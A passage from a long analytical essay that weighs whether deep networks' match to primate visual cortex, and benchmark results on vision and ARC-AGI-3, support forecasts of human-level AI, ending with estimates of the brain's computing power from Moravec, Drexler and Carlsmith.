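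The defender was therefore right that CNNs from 2013 rivalled IT cortex, but only in how easily seven categories can be read from the response to a single glance. When Cadieu and colleagues used the 2013 network to predict the IT responses themselves, it failed to account for over 40% of the explainable variance. Recordings from V4, an earlier area of the ventral stream, predicted IT about as well as the networks did, although V4 was much worse for reading categories, so a system can evidently do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. AlexNet and the 2013 network also predicted nearly the same IT sites well and nearly the same ones badly, with a correlation of 0.96, while V4 did well on a rather different set.

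Two other results in the paper fit poorly with the 2015 argument. People who saw the pictures for 100 milliseconds chose the right category 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best network. By a rough calculation, the networks also used 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the primate visual system.

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014), the top layer of a network selected for its accuracy at recognising objects explained about 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT. This is the most often quoted figure, and *STSBench*, a later paper on another part of the visual system, calls the study a landmark. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena and colleagues, 2019), a network trained to classify photographs reached 51.6% in V1.

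These results are impressive because nobody had trained the networks to resemble a brain. They meet Lindsay's standard that a network should match the visual system in ways that nobody designed. The order of the layers also matches the order of the visual areas. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports that V4, which comes after V1 in the visual pathway, usually corresponds to a higher layer than V1. In an untrained network of the same design, both areas corresponded to the same layer, so the order must come partly from training.

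Still, the network left about half of the predictable variation unexplained, and it is unclear why. That half may reflect incidental details of how monkeys' neurons work, or it may reflect other jobs that IT performs, in which case the network does only part of what the region does.

### Better classifiers, worse predictors

Early on, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting neural responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. If that had continued, engineers competing on ImageNet would also have been producing better models of visual cortex, without intending to.

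Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that the trend had reversed. On three sets of IT recordings from Brain-Score, the most accurate recent networks predicted the neurons' responses less well than their less accurate predecessors did. They found the same when they tested 135 networks on recordings that also showed which parts of a picture the neurons responded to. During these recordings, monkeys looked at different points around each picture, so every part of it passed through the neurons' field of view. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces. In one of the most accurate networks, the units that best fitted these neurons responded strongly to the background.

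The 2015 argument therefore needs a single network that is both accurate and similar to IT. The network that explained 48.5% of IT in 2014 was less accurate than people, and the networks that later beat people on ImageNet were poorer models of IT on these recordings. A forecast that combines the newer networks' accuracy with the older network's similarity to IT assumes a system that nobody had built.

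Linsley and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on parts of an image other than those people had marked as important in an online game. These networks kept their accuracy and predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than the best of the 135 others. Since ordinary designs improved this much with different training, the mismatch seems to come more from what networks learn than from how their layers are arranged.

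However, the new recordings covered only 95 neurons, in regions that respond especially to faces, and each monkey saw only 14 pictures, which the researchers divided into patches. The reversal on the Brain-Score data makes the finding more credible, but later work on more recordings found a plateau instead of a decline.

### Different networks, equal scores

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) raised a different problem in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. They compared nine CNNs with brain scans of 24 people looking at 62 pictures. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.24 million to 138 million weights, and their top-5 error rates on ImageNet ranged from 4.9% to 20.9%.

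Storrs and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which doesn't require pairing units with neurons. For each of the 1,891 possible pairs of 62 pictures, they measured how different the brain's two responses were. They did the same for each network, then checked whether the pairs that produced the most similar responses in the network also did so in the brain. They could also fit the networks to the brain by giving some features more weight than others, and they always tested the result on people and pictures they hadn't used for fitting.

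| State of the networks | Average share of explainable variance in human IT |
|---|---|
| Untrained, features not reweighted | 12% |
| Trained on ImageNet, features not reweighted | About 20% |
| Untrained, features reweighted to fit the brain | 21% |
| Trained and reweighted | 48% |

(The 48% is close to the figure from Yamins and colleagues only by coincidence, as it concerns a different species, method and quantity.)

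After training and fitting, all nine networks did about equally well, and their accuracy on ImageNet made no significant difference. Three predicted a person's brain responses about as well as other people's responses did. That standard is lower than it sounds, because the scans were noisy and people's tables agreed only weakly with one another.

At most, the 48% score supports the claim that the brain has something in common with all nine networks. It can't establish that the brain computes what the 8-layer network computes, because the same reasoning would apply to the 201-layer network, which computes something different. Storrs and colleagues suggest that the common feature is a deep series of filters, each of which covers a limited area. This is worth knowing about the visual cortex, but it is a much looser description than a forecaster needs, since networks that fit it can differ a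 hundredfold in size.

The table also shows how much of the match came from the fitting. Training on ImageNet gave the networks many of the right features but in the wrong proportions, which the researchers had to correct using brain data.

Even the order of the layers may matter less than it seemed. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks on brain scans instead of object labels. When each area from V1 to V4 had its own branch, the network did not need to build features for later areas from those for earlier ones. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that networks trained only on brain scans predict activity in several higher areas about as well as the best networks trained on visual tasks. It also cautions that accurate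 prediction often reveals little about how the brain represents what it sees.

### The critique by Bowers and colleagues

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues turn such doubts into a general criticism. They use an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the position of a mechanical clock's hands even though it contains a circuit rather than gears. Even a perfect predictivity score therefore can't show that two systems work the same way inside.

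They support this with an experiment in which Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to pictures of objects. The patch's position indicated the object's category, and a network trained on these pictures learned to use it. The researchers then used representational similarity to compare the network with recordings from macaque IT. For some arrangements of the patches, the network matched IT about as well as one trained on ordinary photographs, even though it was sorting pictures by the position of the patch.

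To get this result, the researchers had to place the patches so that their distances from one another followed the differences between categories in IT, which in effect put IT's own structure into the pictures. The experiment shows that a high score can be misleading, but not that ordinary networks' scores are misleading for the same reason. Texture is a more realistic worry, because an object's shape and texture nearly always go together in photographs. A network that relies on fur could therefore predict neurons that respond to the outline of a cat. Averaging over thousands of photographs, as Brain-Score does, can't separate shape from texture.

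For this reason, Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments, in which the researcher changes one property of an image and checks whether people and networks react the same way. They argue that networks tested like this "account for almost no results from psychological research". Older psychological models explain more of those results, but they can't take a photograph as input, so they don't appear on the leaderboard.

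They also object that the data are limited. At the time, Brain-Score's tests for IT used data from only three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. One small network scored 0.783 on one test of V1, which put it in the top ten, and 0.245 on another, which put it below 110th place. Rankings that can vary this much between tests are weak evidence of which network is most like a brain.

### The replies

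The journal published the critique in 2023 with 29 short commentaries. The psychologists Galit Yovel and Naphtali Abudarham replied that the older vision models don't show many of the same effects either, while networks do show some of them. Turning images upside down impairs people's recognition of faces much more than their recognition of other objects. Networks show the same effect, but earlier hand-built models don't. This is the kind of controlled result that Bowers and colleagues ask for, and it favours the networks.

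Others accepted most of the criticism but disagreed about how to address it. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, recommend keeping deep learning but choosing tasks closer to what vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled actions. Slagter (2023) thinks that models must treat perception as an active, top-down process. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) agrees that networks often rival people using different strategies, adds that this problem worsens as networks grow, and proposes new ways to train them.

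In their response, Bowers and colleagues deny ever wanting to abandon neural networks. They say the commentators generally agree that current networks explain many psychological findings poorly. The remaining dispute is mainly over how to build better models and whether to call the present ones the best available. Calling them the best available doesn't support the 2015 argument much, because the best available model of vision can still be a poor one.

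Nobody has settled which features of human vision a model must reproduce, which weakens the critique. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues, 2021) had pointed out this problem before the critique appeared. A network that recognises objects as people do but isn't fooled by an optical illusion may lack something essential, or only a side effect of having human eyes. Most illusions are irrelevant to forecasting human-level AI. It matters much more whether the network has the abilities that help people cope with unfamiliar pictures.

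Controlled experiments can be ambiguous too. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* describes an experiment in which people and CNNs reacted the same way to changes in an image's energy, roughly the strength of its visual signal. One explanation is that the image itself causes the effect in almost any system that processes it, in which case the shared reaction would be little evidence of a shared mechanism.

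### Whether scale or new training restores the match

Linsley and colleagues compared networks that various laboratories had trained in various ways, so they couldn't isolate the effect of size. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 models under controlled conditions, varying the design, the number of weights and the number of training images. They then fitted curves to the Brain-Score results, with C as the computing power used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

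neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

The neural score measures how well the models predict neurons, and the behavioural score measures how closely their confusions between objects match those of primates. In the equations, the neural score approaches 0.48 and the behavioural score approaches 1 as C grows. Most of the larger models were already close to the neural limit. Adding images helped more than adding weights, and different designs reached about the same level.

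If both curves hold, a large enough network would confuse the same objects as a primate but predict its neurons' responses no better than today's networks do. That would be good evidence that similar behaviour doesn't require similar internal processing. But the behavioural curve is an extrapolation, and halving the remaining distance to a perfect score takes about 100,000 times as much computing power. The behavioural test is also fairly coarse, and networks have improved much less on measures of error consistency.

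The newest test, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), covers far more brain data. It evaluated over 600 models on eight datasets, which included electrode recordings from macaques and three kinds of human brain measurement. The match again improved with scale and then levelled off on every dataset, so the plateau seems to be general. The decline that Linsley and colleagues found doesn't seem to be, because more accurate networks still tended to match slightly better.

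Training on brain data has so far closed only a tiny part of the gap between networks and the brain. Gokce and colleagues took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and trained it further to predict both neural responses and image labels. Its average correlation with the brain rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The gain carried over to other datasets and was still growing when the brain data ran out, so training on much larger recordings might help more.

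The largest improvement came from fitting the formula on more images, with no change to the network. On one set of macaque recordings, covering about 22,000 images, a linear formula reached a correlation of 0.80, or about 64% of the explainable variance. The early studies had far fewer images, so they probably understated how much the networks and the cortex have in common. A more flexible formula reached 0.85, or about 72%, but a fit that relies more on the formula is weaker evidence that the network itself resembles the cortex.

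Gokce and colleagues caution that better prediction doesn't establish a shared mechanism, and that they used only still images. Experiments that intervene in the brain are a harder test, because a model that only correlates with neural activity need not predict what happens when someone changes that activity. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes using a model to guide weak electrical stimulation of the brain, which altered how primates responded to what they saw. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, used the way a network adjusts its layers during learning to predict how IT changes when macaques learn new objects. Such results support the likeness premise better than a few more points on Brain-Score would, because they concern causes and learning, though only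 for vision in monkeys.

Researchers make a similar claim about language, using the internal activity of language models to predict brain scans of people reading or listening. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues argued from such comparisons that language models and the brain's language areas both work by predicting what comes next. In 2023 Antonello, Vaidya and Huth found that larger language models predicted the scans better. The method is the same as for vision, so the clock objection also applies. A language model could predict activity in the language areas well because the model and the brain respond to the same properties of words, even if they process those words differently.

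## How much of human ability the compared tasks cover

Even a network that matched the ventral stream exactly would cover only object recognition, leaving out the rest of vision and everything else that people do. In a 2022 forecast, Cannell addressed the rest of vision with a claim about neurons, and the rest of human ability with a list of artificial systems that had done well at other tasks.

### What vision does besides labelling

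An image classifier takes one still picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Crossing a road requires little labelling but uses many other visual abilities. A person's eyes jump from point to point, and each glance is sharp only at its centre, so the brain has to join many partly blurred views into one stable scene. It also has to judge how far away a car is and how fast it is coming, keep track of the car while a van hides it, and time the person's next step accordingly. The person may also notice something they weren't looking for, such as a glove on the ground.

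The retina has several abilities that a program for sorting photographs doesn't need. According to a report on the brain's computing power by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the retina can anticipate motion, signal that an expected stimulus failed to appear, adapt to huge changes in brightness, and suppress vision during rapid eye movements.

*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, an online post, began by assuming that image classifiers had matched one brain region, V1, but its writer had abandoned that assumption by the end. The classifier took images of about 250,000 pixels, whereas the eye has about 120 million rods, the cells that detect dim light. This exaggerates the difference, since only about a million cells carry the retina's output to the brain. More seriously, the writer realised that the visual cortex also joins successive glances,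 builds something like a three-dimensional model and follows movement, and that no algorithm of the time came close to people at these tasks.

### The claim that classification is a tenth of vision

Cannell accepted in 2022 that classification is only one of vision's tasks, but estimated that it involves around 10% of vision neurons. Cannell added that deep learning's performance on other visual tasks seems to follow its performance on classification. In the same paragraph, Cannell cited studies of image classifiers' accuracy, but gave no source for the 10% estimate or the claim about other visual tasks.

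The 10% figure is hard to check. Coefficient Giving gave limited weight to estimates based on the visual cortex, partly because it was uncertain what the visual cortex is doing. Without knowing that, nobody can say what share of it classifies objects. The share also depends on how one counts neurons that serve several tasks. For example, a V1 neuron that responds to a vertical edge helps someone both recognise a cup and reach for it. Counting such neurons towards every task they serve makes the shares of all visual tasks add up to well over 100%, while counting only neurons used solely for recognition probably excludes most of V1.

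If classification does make up 10% of vision, and vision takes up a quarter of the cortex, then classification represents 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5% of the cortex. Anyone who argues from classification to human-level AI is drawing a conclusion about the other 97.5%. If results on classification carry over to the other visual tasks, the sample is all of vision, or 25% of the cortex, which is ten times larger. Whether they carry over therefore matters much more than whether classification's true share of vision is 5% or 20%.

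There is some evidence that performance on different visual tasks improves together. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten general-purpose models 54 classic vision tasks in eight families, such as finding edges, separating a surface's colour from the light on it, working out hidden structure and following motion. Each model looked at the images and then wrote a program that drew the answer, for instance by marking every pixel that changed between two photographs. The program had no access to the images. The same three models, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, took the top three places in all eight families.

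Gemini 4 Argon scored highest of the ten models, but it got only 65.2 points out of 100, and the best score on hidden structure was 48.7. All ten models scored 14 to 36 points higher for getting the content roughly right than for getting the outlines exactly right, which shows that recognising what is in a picture is easier for them than showing precisely where it is. The scores don't show how far models are behind people, because some of the correct answers include things that no viewer could see, such as the part of a wall behind a piece of furniture.

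*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) directly compared models with people on tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as tracing a rope through all its crossings or counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. In July 2026, three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of the models, got 10.6% and failed every example of 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. When models could write and run their own image-processing code, they scored between 24.7% and 50.6%.

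The test has only 85 pictures, and Zhang and colleagues designed it so that describing a picture once in words wouldn't be enough. More capable models have appeared since. But networks had passed Karpathy's score on ImageNet in 2015, eleven years earlier, so on some other visual tasks they matched people only long after they did on classification, if at all.

Even an accurate figure for the share of neurons would be a poor measure of the share of ability. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its volume. Coefficient Giving cites reports that some of the very few people without a cerebellum have roughly normal intelligence, although others have serious problems with movement or thinking. It also cites a study of people who had one brain hemisphere surgically removed to treat severe seizures.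 For 34 of 53 patients, IQ changed by less than 15 points.

Abilities don't add up the way neurons do. A surgeon needs sight, steady hands, memory and judgement all at once, so a machine with only three of these can't do three-quarters of the surgeon's work. At best, the number of neurons working on a task shows how much of the brain the task uses. It doesn't measure how hard it is to build a machine that can do the task, or how many jobs depend on it.

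### Whether a benchmark can stand for general ability

The most general objection to the coverage premise is that no set of test questions represents general ability, in vision or anything else. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) take the title of *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything. Its rooms are arbitrary (one holds only carrots), and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues think that researchers similarly treat a few arbitrary benchmarks as if they covered everything.

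They criticize ImageNet's construct validity, which is how well a test measures what people claim it measures. They would expect the designers of a test of general visual ability to choose its tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability. ImageNet's categories instead came from twelve branches of WordNet, an existing database of English words. The branches included mammals, vehicles, furniture, tools and fruit. A list of nouns like this doesn't test whether a system can see that a cup is about to fall off a table.

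The pictures are also a narrow sample. Objects tend to sit in the middle of the frame, and in the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States, compared with about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found a version built from Hindi searches would look very different, even for everyday things such as spices.

The same mistake occurs with language. In January 2021, Microsoft described beating the human score on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, as "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues note that the designers of its predecessor, GLUE, asked colleagues for task ideas and then chose among them largely on practical grounds such as licensing. A high score on tasks chosen this way shows only that a system can do those tasks.

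Raji and colleagues don't think that adding more tasks would solve the problem of limited coverage. They recommend testing systems on specific, well-defined jobs and studying broader abilities by other means, such as analysing errors or removing one component of a system at a time to see what it contributes.

No benchmark can cover every human ability, but a forecaster doesn't need one that does. A poll of 1,000 people can be informative about a country of millions because pollsters have a reasonable idea of who lives there and can sample from all of them. Nobody has a comparable list of human abilities from which to draw a random sample. Adding tasks helps if they are of different kinds, but nobody can calculate a margin of error for the abilities they leave out.

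### How people choose the tasks

A sample is even less reliable if someone chooses it after seeing which tasks machines do well. Cannell's 2022 forecast compares nine artificial systems with brains and parts of brains. The systems include image classifiers, a Go player, a speech recogniser, players of Atari games and Minecraft, and two language models. Cannell picked them by rough impact before doing any calculations, which reasonably protects against picking systems because they fit the theory, but not against picking successes, since a system usually has an impact because it did something well. The list contains no robots, for example. Cannell discussed those separately and attributed their slow progress to limits on power, memory and affordable bodies.

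Suppose people can do 1,000 kinds of task and machines match them at 50. A list of the ten most famous results would probably come from those 50, so it would show machines matching people every time, even though they do so at only 5% of the 1,000 tasks.

A comparison can also cover only part of a single task. Cannell first wrote that the Minecraft system played as well as expert humans. After an organiser of a Minecraft competition for AI objected, Cannell narrowed the claim to crafting diamond tools, which is one of many things an expert player can do.

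Many newer benchmarks have the opposite bias, because their designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as an important characteristic of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. However, some of these puzzles may not be easy for most people. In the second version of the test, at least two ordinary people had solved each puzzle, but as many as ten had tried it.

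Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) selected the questions for *Humanity's First Exam* in two ways that favoured people. The questions are simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several leading models had got it wrong at least once. They later removed questions that fewer than three out of four people had solved, along with many that were ambiguous or had other faults. Human accuracy was 80.3% on the initial questions and 90.8% on those that remained.

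A low score on a test designed to find machine weaknesses shows that a weakness exists, but not how common such weaknesses are.

### Measuring coverage

In 2015, supporters of the argument had to assume that the compared tasks covered enough of human ability, because a network trained on ImageNet could only classify images. Models that handle many tasks have since largely replaced narrow systems, so researchers can test one model on hundreds of different tasks and count how many it can do. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents a single system for using computers, programming, cybersecurity, science and professional work.

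One general model can now cover more than a collection of specialised ones. Tang and colleagues also tested specialised vision methods, which read the images directly, on their 54 tasks. The best method for each task scored 24.6 on average, far below Gemini 4 Argon's 65.2. Many of the specialised methods scored lower because they only roughly fit the task. Those that fit well could do much better than the general models. For example, a network made for retinal images scored 97.5 on a task where the best general model scored 18.8.

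Tests from early and mid-2026 found large gaps in general models' visual abilities. *BabyVision* (2026) reports that leading models struggled in January with visual tasks that young children solve, such as finding the piece that fits a hole. *VisGym* (2026) tested models on visual tasks that take several steps, and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 46.6% of the time on the easy version and 26.0% on the hard one. Models often lost track of what had changed between steps. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) had tested 38 models by July, and none exceeded 60% accuracy on fine visual tasks such as counting objects.

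By November the best models were doing much better on simple questions. Kelly and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try, compared with 90.8% for people, even though the questions had been selected in people's favour. The selection used older models, which is probably why the newest ones got so few wrong.

Kelly and colleagues were more interested in consistency. They wrote three variants of each question, and a model passed only if it answered the original and all three variants correctly on each of four tries. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on this measure and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. Across the 18 models, visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its consistency fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks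 but only 3.1 points on vision tasks.

Each person answered a question only once, and only in its original version, so the results don't show how often people would get all four versions right. If a person has a 90.8% chance of getting each version right, and mistakes are independent, they will get all four right about 68% of the time. Real mistakes may not be independent, so this is only a rough estimate, but it gives no reason to think that people would beat GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%, even on such simple questions.

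People and models also scored worst on different kinds of questions. People did worst on mathematical and symbolic questions (76%) and best on vision (84%), while the models did best on the mathematical ones (98%) and worst on vision (83%). The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A test designer can therefore make either side look better by changing the mix of questions, without making any question unfair.

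Vision is now often the weak point of general-purpose models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception, 41% to inferring things the picture doesn't show directly, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. This complicates the 2015 argument, which held that machines had already caught up with humans in vision and inferred from this that they could do the same in other abilities.

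Better vision wouldn't fix every failure, because a model can read a picture of a puzzle well enough and still fail to plan a solution. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) tested models on planning how to push boxes around a grid. GPT-6.1 solved 61.8% of the levels from pictures and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.2%. Replacing the pictures with text descriptions changed these results by less than five percentage points, so reading the picture wasn't the main difficulty. As the number of boxes rose from one to three, GPT-6.1's success rate with pictures fell from 78.7% to 45.3%.

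### ARC-AGI-3

The measured gap between humans and models can close quickly, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, the third ARC-AGI test. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve all the games and frontier models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

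The setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model. The standard setup is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. But for comparing a model with a person, the adapted setup seems fairer in this respect, since people can remember their thinking from one move to the next without writing it down.

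ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it, which is fairly demanding because it leaves out everyone who failed. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after models could complete the games.

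The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for declaring an AGI era based on the 99.9% score, when the same model scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's own software. OpenAI's announcement also lists other results, including 98% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. But even a score of 100% on both setups would only measure performance on one kind of game. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

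The games also take place entirely on a screen, as do the tasks that Kelly, Tang and Zhang and their colleagues used. None of these tests requires a model to control a body. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model could carry a full cup across a crowded room. Most adults can do that while talking, although it combines depth, motion, balance and attention to other people.

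## Estimating the computing power of a whole brain from one matched region

Some forecasters try to get from one human ability to all of them by arithmetic. They take a machine that does one brain region's job, find out how much computing power it uses, and scale up to the whole brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Coefficient Giving, calls this the functional method. As a formula:

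whole-brain FLOP/s = M / (s × r)

Here M is the computing power the machine needs to work at human speed, s is the share of the region's work that the machine does, and r is the region's share of the brain. Suppose a machine uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s (ten billion operations a second) to do a tenth of the work of a region that makes up 1% of the brain. All of the region's work would take 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and the whole brain's work would take 10¹³.

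Only M is easy to measure. The value of r depends on whether one counts neurons, synapses, volume or energy, and s is usually a guess. The formula also works only if the rest of the brain needs about as much computing power for its size as the matched region does.

### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec applied the method to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood the retina fairly well, and robot vision programs already did something similar. As Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes it, each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports on edges or movement in one patch of the image. A robot vision program needed about 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

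10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. The two figures agree if Kasparov's brain was about a thirtieth as efficient at chess as it could be, which Moravec thought plausible. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a guess of 1/3,000, which implies a brain 100 times more powerful, would have been about as easy to defend.

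In the 1980s, Moravec had scaled up from the same retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ (Moravec, 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*). He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate tenfold.

Carlsmith compares several ways of scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. The brain has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, 4,000 to 100,000 times the mass or volume, and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, and it uses about 4,000 times as much energy. Scaling Moravec's 10⁹ by these ratios gives between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about the retina itself, which is listed as weighing 0.02 grams in one source and 0.4 grams in another.

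Neuron count and volume can't both be reliable guides, because neurons are packed more tightly in some places than in others. In *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (2013), Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues counted the neurons in slices of one woman's right cerebral cortex. At the back of the brain, where V1 is, the relationship between volume and number of neurons differed from that in the rest of the cortex.

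How the retina's job is defined makes an even bigger difference. Moravec counted only the detection of edges and movement, but the retina does more. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict exactly when the retina's output cells will fire. Carlsmith estimates that two of these networks use about 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, compared with the 1,000 calculations Moravec allowed. Those figures imply 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. With Moravec's figures included, retina-based estimates for the brain run from 10¹² to 10²⁰, a factor of 100 million.

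The high figures are probably overestimates. One of the networks would use about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the responses of 2,500 cells to an image of 50 by 50 pixels. An efficient image classifier uses about half as much to process ten much larger images a second and identify the object in each. Carlsmith suspects that the retina networks do more arithmetic than the retina's job requires, and treats them as weak evidence.

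The retina is also an unusual sample of the brain. It changes less with experience than the cortex does, has fewer connections, and sends most of its signals in one direction. Matching the rest of the brain could therefore take more computing power than an estimate scaled up from the retina. Moravec argued that such an estimate might instead be too high, because vision is so important to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue.

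### Drexler's one-petaflop machine

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares the fraction of a machine's capacity that an AI system uses for a task with the fraction of the brain's activity that a person would need for the same task. He uses only fractions to avoid converting nerve cells into computer operations. His machine performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or one petaflop per second. If a task takes up a thousandth of a brain but only a hundred-thousandth of the machine, the machine has the capacity of 100 brains.

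Drexler's fraction of the brain is the product s × r from the formula, so his comparisons are easy to convert into estimates for the whole brain.

| Task | System | Computing power at human speed | Assumed share of the brain | Implied whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | Google's Inception | 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 0.1% | 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| Transcribing speech | Baidu's Deep Speech 2 | 10⁹ FLOP/s | 0.1% | 10¹² FLOP/s |
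| Translating text | Google's translation network | 10¹¹ FLOP/s | 1% | 10¹³ FLOP/s |

The first row assumes that the visual cortex is a tenth of the brain and that Inception, the design behind GoogLeNet, does 1% of the visual cortex's work. For speech, Drexler assumes that the relevant cortex is 1% of the brain and that transcription uses a tenth of it. He thinks translation could plausibly use 1% of the brain's activity, counting vocabulary, grammar and idiom but not broader understanding of the text. He also includes Moravec's retina comparison, which implies that the machine equals about 10 brains, or more than 100 if an active retina works harder than average brain tissue.

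Drexler concludes that a one-petaflop machine probably equals or exceeds the human brain in raw computing capacity. In 2017 the chip company NVIDIA was selling a machine almost that powerful for $150,000. Drexler adds that such a machine could train the vision and speech networks in hours and the translation network in weeks, much less time than a person takes to learn these skills.

The conclusion depends less on the guesses in the table than it may appear to, because it only requires each task to use more than a certain minimum share of the brain's activity. For the brain to be more powerful than the machine, classifying images would have to take less than a hundred-thousandth of its activity, and transcribing speech less than a millionth. If activity were spread evenly over the brain's 86 billion neurons, a millionth of it would be the activity of 86,000 neurons. Drexler finds it implausible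 that every one of these tasks would need so little. For the early stages of vision, he considers anything from 0.1% to 10% defensible, and the table uses 0.1%.

However, the comparisons give similar answers partly because one person chose all the fractions. The comparisons could also share an error. If each network does a shallow version of what people do, fixing its faults might take far more computing power, and every estimate in the table would be too low. Drexler acknowledges that no part of the brain does quite the same task as any of these machines. A person who translates a sentence normally also understands it, and it isn't clear that the brain has a separate process that translates without understanding.

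### Carlsmith and the visual cortex

Carlsmith's own estimate starts with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier whose top-5 error of about 5% is close to Karpathy's. It uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second (although Karpathy took about a minute to label one), so matching human speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith estimates that V1 has 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons and the whole visual cortex 1% to 10%. Carlsmith then guesses how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes into anything like image classification, and includes a factor for the extra computing power a network would need to classify images as well as people really do.

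| Estimate | Share of the region's capacity | Share of the whole brain | Extra computing power | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

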